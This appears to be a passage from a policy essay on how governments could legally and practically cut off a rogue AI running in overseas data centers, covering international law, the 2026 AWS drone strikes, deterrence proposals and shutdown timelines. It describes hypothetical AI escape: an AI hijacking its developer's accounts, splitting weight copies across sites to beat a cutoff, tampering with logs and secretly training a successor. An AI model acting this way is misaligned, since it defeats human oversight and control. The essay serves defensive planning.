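The Corfu Channel judgment is also a warning against self-help. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The court unanimously found that this violated Albanian sovereignty. But it accepted Albania's failures as extenuating circumstances and imposed no penalty on Britain beyond the finding itself, while Albania had to pay Britain about £844,000. A government that briefly shut down a rogue AI's servers after a host had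 ignored clear warnings might likewise break the law but face little penalty.

### Countermeasures, necessity and self-defense

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules on countermeasures and necessity in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. The right of self-defense appears in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

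| | Countermeasures | Necessity | Self-defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | The host has broken an obligation to the state that acts | A grave and imminent danger threatens an essential interest | An armed attack; many states also accept an imminent one |
| Does the host have to be at fault? | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Can it justify force? | No | No, on the usual reading | Yes |
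| Other main conditions | A demand to comply; a proportionate response, reversible where possible | No other way to avert the danger; no serious harm to the host's essential interests; no contribution to the danger by the state that acts | Necessary and proportionate force; an immediate report to the Security Council |

A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state takes to make another state obey the law. Suppose the UAE refused to act on Germany's evidence while the attacks on hospitals continued. Germany could argue that the UAE was breaching its Corfu Channel duty, and respond by shutting down the servers remotely. The rules favor countermeasures that can be reversed, and the UAE could restart the machines after a clean shutdown. In an emergency, Germany could act without the usual notice or offer to negotiate.

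Germany would have no such right against a host that was still investigating in good faith. If Germany had traced the attacks to the wrong building, it would itself have broken the law. An AI that was secretly training a successor might not yet have harmed any other country, so no government could easily claim to be the injured party. Countermeasures are also supposed to make the host change its behavior, but Germany would be doing what the host should have done.

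Many Western governments, including those of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, accept that countermeasures can include cyber operations. Other governments are wary, and UN talks on cyber rules collapsed in 2017 after Cuba and others objected to proposed language on military and other responses to cyberattacks. Estonia has argued that one country can take countermeasures on another's behalf, but France disagrees. Under the French view, the United States could not shut down the servers for Germany.

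Necessity, which a host could also plead against an investor's claim, fits better when the host has done nothing wrong. If the attacks began at 2 a.m. and no Emirati official with authority answered the phone, Germany could argue that a ten-minute remote shutdown was the only way to save patients. That test is strict, so if OpenAI could stop the job from San Francisco, Germany would have to ask OpenAI first. A state also can't plead necessity if it contributed to the danger. This would be a particular problem for the United States, because the UAE could reply that an American company had built the AI under American supervision.

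The best-known precedent for necessity is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967. The British government bombed the wreck to burn its remaining oil, and no state protested. But the tanker lay in international waters and was no longer in use. In 1997 the ICJ accepted necessity as part of customary law but rejected Hungary's use of it to abandon a dam project on the Danube. The court found the environmental dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them. A government that feared what an AI might do next year would face the same difficulty. Germany and the Netherlands have accepted that necessity can apply to cyber operations in narrow circumstances.

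Self-defense is the only one of these justifications that could cover a military strike. Its supporters argue that a state under attack from foreign territory may respond there if the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attackers. An early case came in 1837, when a British force crossed from Canada into New York and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Secretary of State Daniel Webster answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming," with no choice of means. A strike on a data center could meet even Webster's test if an AI running there was shutting down power plants and killing people, and the host refused to intervene.

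A cyberattack counts as an armed attack only if its effects are about as serious as those of a military one, so an AI stealing money or copying itself would not count. The AI would also be neither a state nor an armed group. In 2005 the ICJ rejected Uganda's claim of self-defense for its operations in Congo, partly because Congo was not responsible for the rebel attacks at issue. The court left open whether very large attacks by irregular forces could justify self-defense. The UAE is clearly able to cut power to a site in Abu Dhabi, so a state that attacked the site would have to show that the UAE was unwilling to do so.

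The United States relied on this doctrine in 2014 to justify strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria, and Australia, Canada and Turkey used similar reasoning the following year. Syria protested. Mexico has repeatedly questioned the doctrine and convened an informal meeting of Security Council members about it in 2021.

States have reacted inconsistently to strikes on facilities that might become dangerous later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, few governments objected. Politics would probably shape the reaction to an attack on a data center as much as law would, but a government that bombed a Gulf campus because it predicted future danger would have a very weak legal case.

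### What the March 2026 strikes did

Military force can disrupt data centers, as Iran showed on March 1, 2026, when its drones damaged three AWS facilities during its war with the United States and Israel. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said that two facilities in the UAE were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged the third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and firefighting caused water damage. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

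In the UAE, the local fire department shut off both outside power and the generators at an AWS data center, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn them back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. This is rare evidence of a host country's emergency services cutting all power to a large cloud facility. It was an easy case, since the building was on fire and AWS had no reason to resist.

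AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and network connections, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The drones hit two zones in the UAE, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*. The UAE region has three, so even customers who had spread their work across two zones could lose both. About 60 AWS services went down at first. AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage," according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

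Some customers recovered faster than others. EnterpriseAM, a business news service that itself used AWS, reported that the app and contact center of the bank ADCB were still down a few days later. The ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and the trading app Sarwa had already recovered. Affected services were coming back as they moved to AWS facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM moved its website to another country and restored the missing data by hand from its office computers.

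Repairing the buildings took far longer. Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again later in March. On April 30, Amazon said restoring its UAE operations would take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. The damage there had affected several zones and was more than AWS's backup arrangements could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data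 centers* (2026) reported that the affected sites in both countries were still down the next day. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update in the coming months, but gave no date for full service. It also said most customers had resumed operations in other regions.

The strikes show that large data centers are physically vulnerable. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a big cluster offline, and that even expensive defenses may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. But Iran could not choose which programs to stop. Its drones stopped a bank's app and food deliveries along with everything else running in the buildings, and programs with a backup elsewhere soon returned.

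A rogue AI with copies in other countries could keep running after a strike, probably without waiting for anyone to restore a backup. If its only copy was on the destroyed drives, the strike could eliminate it permanently, whereas cutting the power would not. The attacker could not safely find out whether the AI had survived, because nobody could inspect drives in a burning building under another government's control.

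The strikes are better evidence that force can remove computing capacity. An AI that needed hundreds of thousands of chips to train a successor could not easily find them elsewhere, so losing a site for six months would set the AI back much more than losing a site set back Careem. A host government could cause almost the same delay by cutting the power and posting guards, without killing anyone or destroying hospital records stored in the same building.

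### If the AI has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse emergency, in which an AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens humanity and the survival of the US government. The study examines three methods that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and worldwide. It excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centers. It also excludes physical strikes on computing and power infrastructure, because they would be hard to carry out globally.

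The first method is to explode nuclear weapons in space so their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer finds the effect on computers highly uncertain, partly because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse and large data centers may be especially well shielded. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the AI, leaving people less able to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

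Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably wouldn't work either. Physically disconnecting its main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and almost every country would have to agree. Traffic could still take other routes. Even a complete shutdown would only keep the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. Defenders would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached.

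The third method is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to hunt down its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers this more likely to work, since governments could give the hunters whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But the idea is speculative. A hunter independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape human control, and restrictions meant to prevent that could make it too weak to win.

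Vermeer concludes that these tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should coordinate before a crisis so that each can respond quickly on its own territory. This supports shutdowns by host governments, although the study does not assess them. Host governments would still need to locate the right hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists emergency shutdown of a data center among the abilities governments may need, but warns that finding the hardware a rogue AI is using could be "very difficult or effectively impossible." A government acting without the host's consent would find this even harder, because it could not ask the host for power readings or send inspectors into the data center.

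### Threatening sabotage in advance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments threaten sabotage before anyone builds an AI that could escape control. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

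"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, could overpower all its rivals and perhaps neutralize their nuclear weapons. Rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully, so they would prefer to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, each has less reason to race to build superintelligence. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open attacks on data centers. To reduce the risk of war, the paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear, allow inspections and spare ordinary AI services.

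In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out one clear reason for sabotage, a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human involvement. They warn that this could lead to a loss of control that would endanger even the developer's allies. The threat of sabotage is therefore also meant to prevent rogue AIs, but it works by influencing governments and companies. An AI that had already escaped would have a strong reason to copy itself elsewhere before the attack.

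Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments cannot reliably observe a rival's progress, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the thresholds for sabotage are unclear and hard to monitor. David Abecassis suggests that AI-led research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say this would take months to years. They also argue that vague threats can deter, and that uncertainty about the American response may have deterred cyberattacks on the US power grid.

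Analysts also disagree about whether the threat of sabotage would change anyone's behavior. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it might as well continue and hope it isn't sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending against sabotage is expensive and would slow the project down, and that a country that continued after repeated warnings would have revealed its intentions. Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. In work with Oscar Delaney, he questions whether one country could gain a decisive lead at all, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.

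MIRI doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress, and the Iranian strikes offer evidence for and against that view. The strikes disabled buildings for months, but services with capacity elsewhere recovered quickly, and a large AI developer might have other clusters too. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily. The reported plan to move parts of Stargate UAE underground could test that belief.

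Hendrycks and Khoja's legal claim is weaker. They describe sabotage as self-defense and say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. But a training run is not an armed attack under the UN Charter, and the Security Council's response to the Osirak bombing suggests that fear of a future weapon would not be enough to justify self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

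The proposal is mainly about rival powers, but overseas data centers would bring their hosts into the conflict. If China attacked an American AI project in Abu Dhabi, it would violate Emirati sovereignty, and Emirati workers could die in a dispute over decisions made in San Francisco. The UAE would therefore have a strong reason to demand inspections before hosting such a project. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and greater resilience, an approach that would be much safer for hosts.

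A treaty could also provide consent in advance. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. It would allow narrow airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and any use of force would have to stop once the threat was gone. A host that had signed would have little basis for objecting to the milder measures, but lawyers would disagree about whether its signature could justify bombing it if it later objected. Hosts that had not signed would keep all their rights under the UN Charter.

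The African Union already has a treaty of this kind, in which its members agreed that it could intervene in any of their countries to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, whose government threatened to fight it. The next month, African leaders decided not to send the troops.

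## How long a cutoff abroad takes

A host government willing to stop a rogue AI can still act too late. Two terabytes of model weights can leave a data center in under three minutes over a fast link, while a formal request for legal help from another country usually takes months. Working out whom to ask and whether to believe the warning takes officials far longer than disconnecting the equipment.

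### Where the time goes

Someone first has to detect the problem and find the site. A decision-maker then has to accept the warning and send a request to the host state, which has to issue an order, carry it out and confirm that it worked. Nobody appears to have timed these stages for a rogue AI, so the table lists the closest documented cases alongside assumptions about a large site whose location is public.

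| Stage | Closest documented time | Assumption for a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 11 days, the median for intruders in cases the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024 | Minutes to weeks |
| Find the site | Weeks for Kazakhstan's unregistered cryptocurrency mines | Minutes with a current register of chips, hours without one |
| Convince a decision-maker | About a day of talks before the June 2026 order to Anthropic | 30 minutes to several days |
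| Send the request | Under an hour for most police contact points to answer a test message | 15 minutes to a day |
| Issue the host's order | Same day, when Malaysia announced it would advise operators to avoid seven blacklisted companies | Minutes to days |
| Carry out the order | 15 minutes to stop a 5,500-mile fuel pipeline | Minutes for the network, hours for the power |
| Confirm the shutdown | No close case | Two hours to a day |

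Detection may well be the longest stage, and agreements between governments can do little to shorten it. Mandiant's figure is for intruders who broke into company networks and tried to stay hidden. A developer can log almost everything its own model does, which should make a rogue AI easier to catch, unless the AI has learned to tamper with the logs. The timings that follow start from the first credible alarm, but a careful AI might finish copying itself before anyone raises an alarm.

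A huge physical system can stop quickly when the person on duty has the authority to stop it. Shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a control-room computer. A supervisor ordered a halt, and staff began closing the system at about 5:55 and finished by 6:10. A data center in Abu Dhabi could probably lose its network connection just as quickly, but anyone seeking the cutoff from abroad might first have to persuade a foreign government, which Colonial did not have to do.

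### Mutual legal assistance

Prosecutors ordinarily ask another country's authorities for help through mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor drafts a request, and a central authority, usually in the justice ministry, reviews it and sends it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against their own law and pass it to a prosecutor or judge, who may send the police. Such a request could get servers seized as evidence, which would also shut them down.

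An official assessment in 2013 and 2014 found that replies to requests for mutual legal assistance took six to 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a guide by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. There does not seem to be a good newer figure in months, but prosecutors still complain about the delay. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's police and judicial cooperation agencies, surveyed EU judicial authorities for their *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026). Of those who answered, 73% named the length of the procedure as a main problem with countries outside the EU in 2024, and 38% named the lack of timely replies in urgent cases. The survey also found that 41% had asked a company abroad for data that no longer existed by the time they asked.

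It is hard to predict how quickly the UAE or Malaysia would reply to a request. The UAE received 516 requests in 2025, up from 492 the year before, according to Gulf News' *New legal reforms and tighter supervision boost UAE’s financial crime defences*, so an urgent request would compete with more than one new request a day. FATF, the international standard-setter on money laundering, rated Malaysia's cooperation with other countries as moderately effective in *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025), and found that Malaysia still made too little use of legal assistance in most investigations.

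Mutual legal assistance also normally requires a criminal case. If an AI is quietly training a successor, there may be no offense that both countries recognize and no person to name as a suspect.

EU rules that apply from August 2026 let authorities order a company in another member state to hand over data within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The rules do not cover shutdowns, but governments could write a similar deadline into a cutoff agreement. That deadline would need to be shorter, because a two-terabyte model can be transferred out over a 1-gigabit-per-second link in 4.4 hours.

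### Contact points that answer at any hour

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to keep a contact point open day and night. The Council of Europe, the human rights organization that administers the convention, reported that 81 countries had one by November 2025 and that most were police units (*Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points*, 2025). It sometimes sends all the contact points a message and times the replies.

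In a test of the Council of Europe's 24/7 Network of contact points on February 19, 2024, 24 of 68 countries replied within 15 minutes and 38 within an hour, but hearing from all of them took 30 hours (*Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points*, 2024). In a test the previous June, 42 replies arrived within an hour, but the slowest country took up to six days (Council of Europe, 2023).

A warning can therefore usually reach a foreign police officer within an hour, but a test only requires the officer to reply. In real cases, countries mainly use the network to request data preservation, in which a company saves logs or emails before someone deletes them and keeps its servers running. An officer who received a request to shut down a campus would probably have to find a minister or regulator with the power to order it, which on a weekend could take longer than replying to a test.

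A second protocol to the convention would speed up help when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. It also covers data and evidence. By June 2026, only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had joined it, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia do not belong to the convention, which is the bigger problem for overseas AI sites. Malaysia has been invited to join and has until September 2030 to accept. Its Senate adopted a new Cybercrimes Act in July (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), which may make joining easier.

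A newer UN treaty provides for a similar network, but it does not take effect until 90 days after 40 states have ratified it, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. By July 2026, three had ratified it, including Qatar. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia had signed but not ratified it, and the UAE is not listed as a signatory in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

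EU Cyber Direct notes that the UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity has a directory of national contacts. All four host countries also belong to Interpol, which runs a round-the-clock police network. A government could use either to send a warning about a rogue AI, but neither requires the recipient to act on it.

The recipient also has to know the warning is real. In June, the convention's members discussed a possible project on verifying cross-border requests, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). A cutoff would need a simpler check that works immediately, such as the voice confirmation suggested for the model shutdown clause.

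### Takedowns on a single day

Police can disable servers in many countries at once if they have time to prepare. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over hundreds of servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers whose operators sold other criminals access to victims. German investigators had been working on the case since August 2018. The police also used Emotet's servers to send the infected computers an update that removed the malware three months later.

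Operation Endgame, a series of actions against similar networks, began publicly in May 2024. Police in several countries took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 internet domains, Fortune (2024) reported. A year later, they took down more than 300 servers in four days, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). Another phase disabled 1,025 servers, Eurojust reported. In June 2026, police disabled 326 more in a week. The authorities had planned that week together and had been cooperating since 2022, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

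Much of the preparation is legal paperwork. Before an operation against a criminal proxy service, officials from four countries met several times in The Hague and sent judicial requests to Bulgaria, Germany, Hungary and Romania. They then took down 24 servers in seven countries on March 11, Eurojust reported. Operation Alice, which shut down more than 373,000 dark web sites with the help of 23 countries, started in March 2026 after an investigation begun in 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Europol-backed operation shuts down thousands of dark web fraud sites* (2026).

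When police spend years preparing to shut down servers, they spend much of that time looking for hidden machines and their anonymous owners. A large AI data center should take less preparation because its location is usually public and its operator will normally cooperate. Nobody can spend years preparing for a particular rogue AI that does not exist yet, but governments could settle the legal authority, contacts and wiring plans for each site in advance, leaving only the details of the incident to fill in.

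A takedown may not last, even if it took years of work. Criminals had rebuilt Emotet by November 2021, ten months after police took it over. The 2025 phase of Endgame targeted successors to groups that police had disrupted the year before, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* (2025). A rogue AI that kept one copy of its weights could also come back once it found new servers.

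### The race against copying

The time needed to copy a model is the size of its weights in bits divided by the speed of the link. Two terabytes of weights is 16 trillion bits, so copying them over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second takes 160 seconds.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
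| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

Real transfers are somewhat slower, because part of the traffic is overhead and the receiving computer may not keep up. An AI could halve the time by storing each weight with half as many bits, though this would usually make the model somewhat less capable. Either way, ordinary mutual legal assistance is far too slow to contain an AI. Even if the host replied in six months, the fast end of the old estimate, the AI would need only about 1 megabit a second to finish copying itself first, far less than most home connections provide.

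These times are the main reason to cut the network before the power, since batteries and generators can keep the servers running for hours. Suppose an AI starts copying itself at 1 gigabit a second just as the order arrives. It will have sent less than 2% of its weights if the links go down after five minutes, but 90% if officials start with the power and need four hours to stop everything. An incomplete copy is probably useless as a working model, but the AI could send the rest if someone restored the links while its servers were still running.

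At 100 gigabits a second, a five-minute response would come too late to stop the copying. Only a limit on outgoing traffic, set before the emergency, would slow the copying enough for people to react. A limit of 100 megabits a second would still let the site send about 4,000 answers of 500 words each every second, though a very busy site might need more. The limit would have to be enforced by equipment that the AI could not reconfigure.

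A cutoff can still be worth making after the AI has sent its weights elsewhere, because the copy needs chips to run on. If the copy were on a rented cluster of 800 H100s, shutting down the first two buildings of Stargate UAE, with their projected 253,000 H100-equivalents, would still take away 99.7% of the AI's computing power. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting replacements would cost about $12 million a day, assuming that many were available.

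The original site would also hold evidence of where the copies went. Waiting is more harmful when the AI needs very little computing power to do damage, for instance by publishing stolen secrets or triggering a cyberattack it has already prepared. In those cases a shutdown two days later may achieve almost nothing.

### One emergency in three countries

Suppose an American developer runs the same model in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Johor. At 6 p.m. on a Friday in January, its staff in San Francisco discover that the model has taken over their management accounts and has just started sending its weights out of all three sites, at 1 gigabit a second from each. The developer's own stop commands no longer work, so someone in each country has to disconnect the site. It is 6 a.m. on Saturday in Abu Dhabi, 5 a.m. in Riyadh and 10 a.m. in Johor, and Saturday is the only day of the week that all three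 governments take off.

The table shows how long after the alarm each step might be complete. The US decision takes a day in the unprepared case, as it did in June 2026. The other times are assumptions.

| Step completed | Abu Dhabi, unprepared | Riyadh, unprepared | Johor, unprepared | All three, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer identifies the buildings and servers | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 15 minutes |
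| US government decides to ask for a cutoff | 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours | 45 minutes |
| Request reaches someone with authority | 33 hours | 36 hours | 36 hours | 1 hour |
| Host issues its order | 39 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Network links are off | 41 hours | 50 hours | 74 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Servers have no power | 47 hours | 56 hours | 98 hours | 5 hours 10 minutes |

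In the unprepared case, Abu Dhabi acts first because a few senior people can give the order. Saudi officials wait for a decision from the crown prince. Malaysian officials ask for evidence, as they did over the American chip rules, and then use their emergency power over networks. They need another day to settle the legal basis for cutting the electricity. By the time the first site loses its connection, it could have sent out nine complete copies of the model.

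In the prepared case, the three hosts have accepted the model shutdown clause and practiced it. A register shows where the developer's servers are, a US duty officer can order a pause without waiting for a cabinet meeting, and each host's duty officer confirms the order by voice. The operators then have 30 minutes to cut the links and four hours to cut the power. By the time they cut the links, each site has sent only 37.5% of the weights.

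The AI can still get a complete copy out if each site sends a different third of the file to the same place. The copy would be complete after 89 minutes, 11 minutes before the links go down. The governments could prevent this by cutting the links within 15 minutes of the order instead of 30. Limiting traffic to 100 megabits a second at each site would give them much more time, because the three sites together would then need almost 15 hours. The same limit would not be enough for the unprepared governments, since the first of them cuts its links 26 hours after the copy would be complete.

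### When several hosts must act

The chance that every host acts in time falls quickly as the number of hosts grows. If each host independently has a 90% chance of acting in time, the chance that all of them do is about 73% with three hosts and 59% with five. To have a 90% chance of stopping all five sites, each host would need about a 98% chance of acting in time.

Independence means that one host's failure makes another's no more or less likely. In practice, the same weak evidence might fail to convince any of the hosts, or several might wait to see what a powerful neighbor does. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all five succeeding would rise to 90%, but the chance that nobody acted would also rise, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

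Hosts can also hinder each other, for example if they all need the same few engineers from the developer. In the worst case, where no two hosts ever fail in the same attempt, five hosts that are each 90% reliable would all succeed only half the time. If the cutoff is staggered, the AI may notice the first site go offline and speed up its copying from the others. Governments should therefore agree on one time for all five, as police do for a takedown, unless waiting for the slowest host would give the AI time to finish copying.

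Whether partial success is enough depends on what the cutoff has to achieve. Suppose the five sites are the same size and the AI needs at least half of their combined chips to train a successor. Cutting off any three sites would then stop the training. If each host independently has a 90% chance of acting in time, at least three would do so about 99% of the time. On average, the hosts would remove 90% of the computing power, whether or not their failures were independent.

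If the aim is to keep the weights from spreading and the only copies are at those five sites, cutting off four of them may achieve nothing, because the fifth can still send out the whole model. Real sites also differ in size and network connections. A government that can reach only one host in the first hour should call the one with the most chips if it wants to stop training, or the one with the fastest outgoing link if it wants to prevent an escape.
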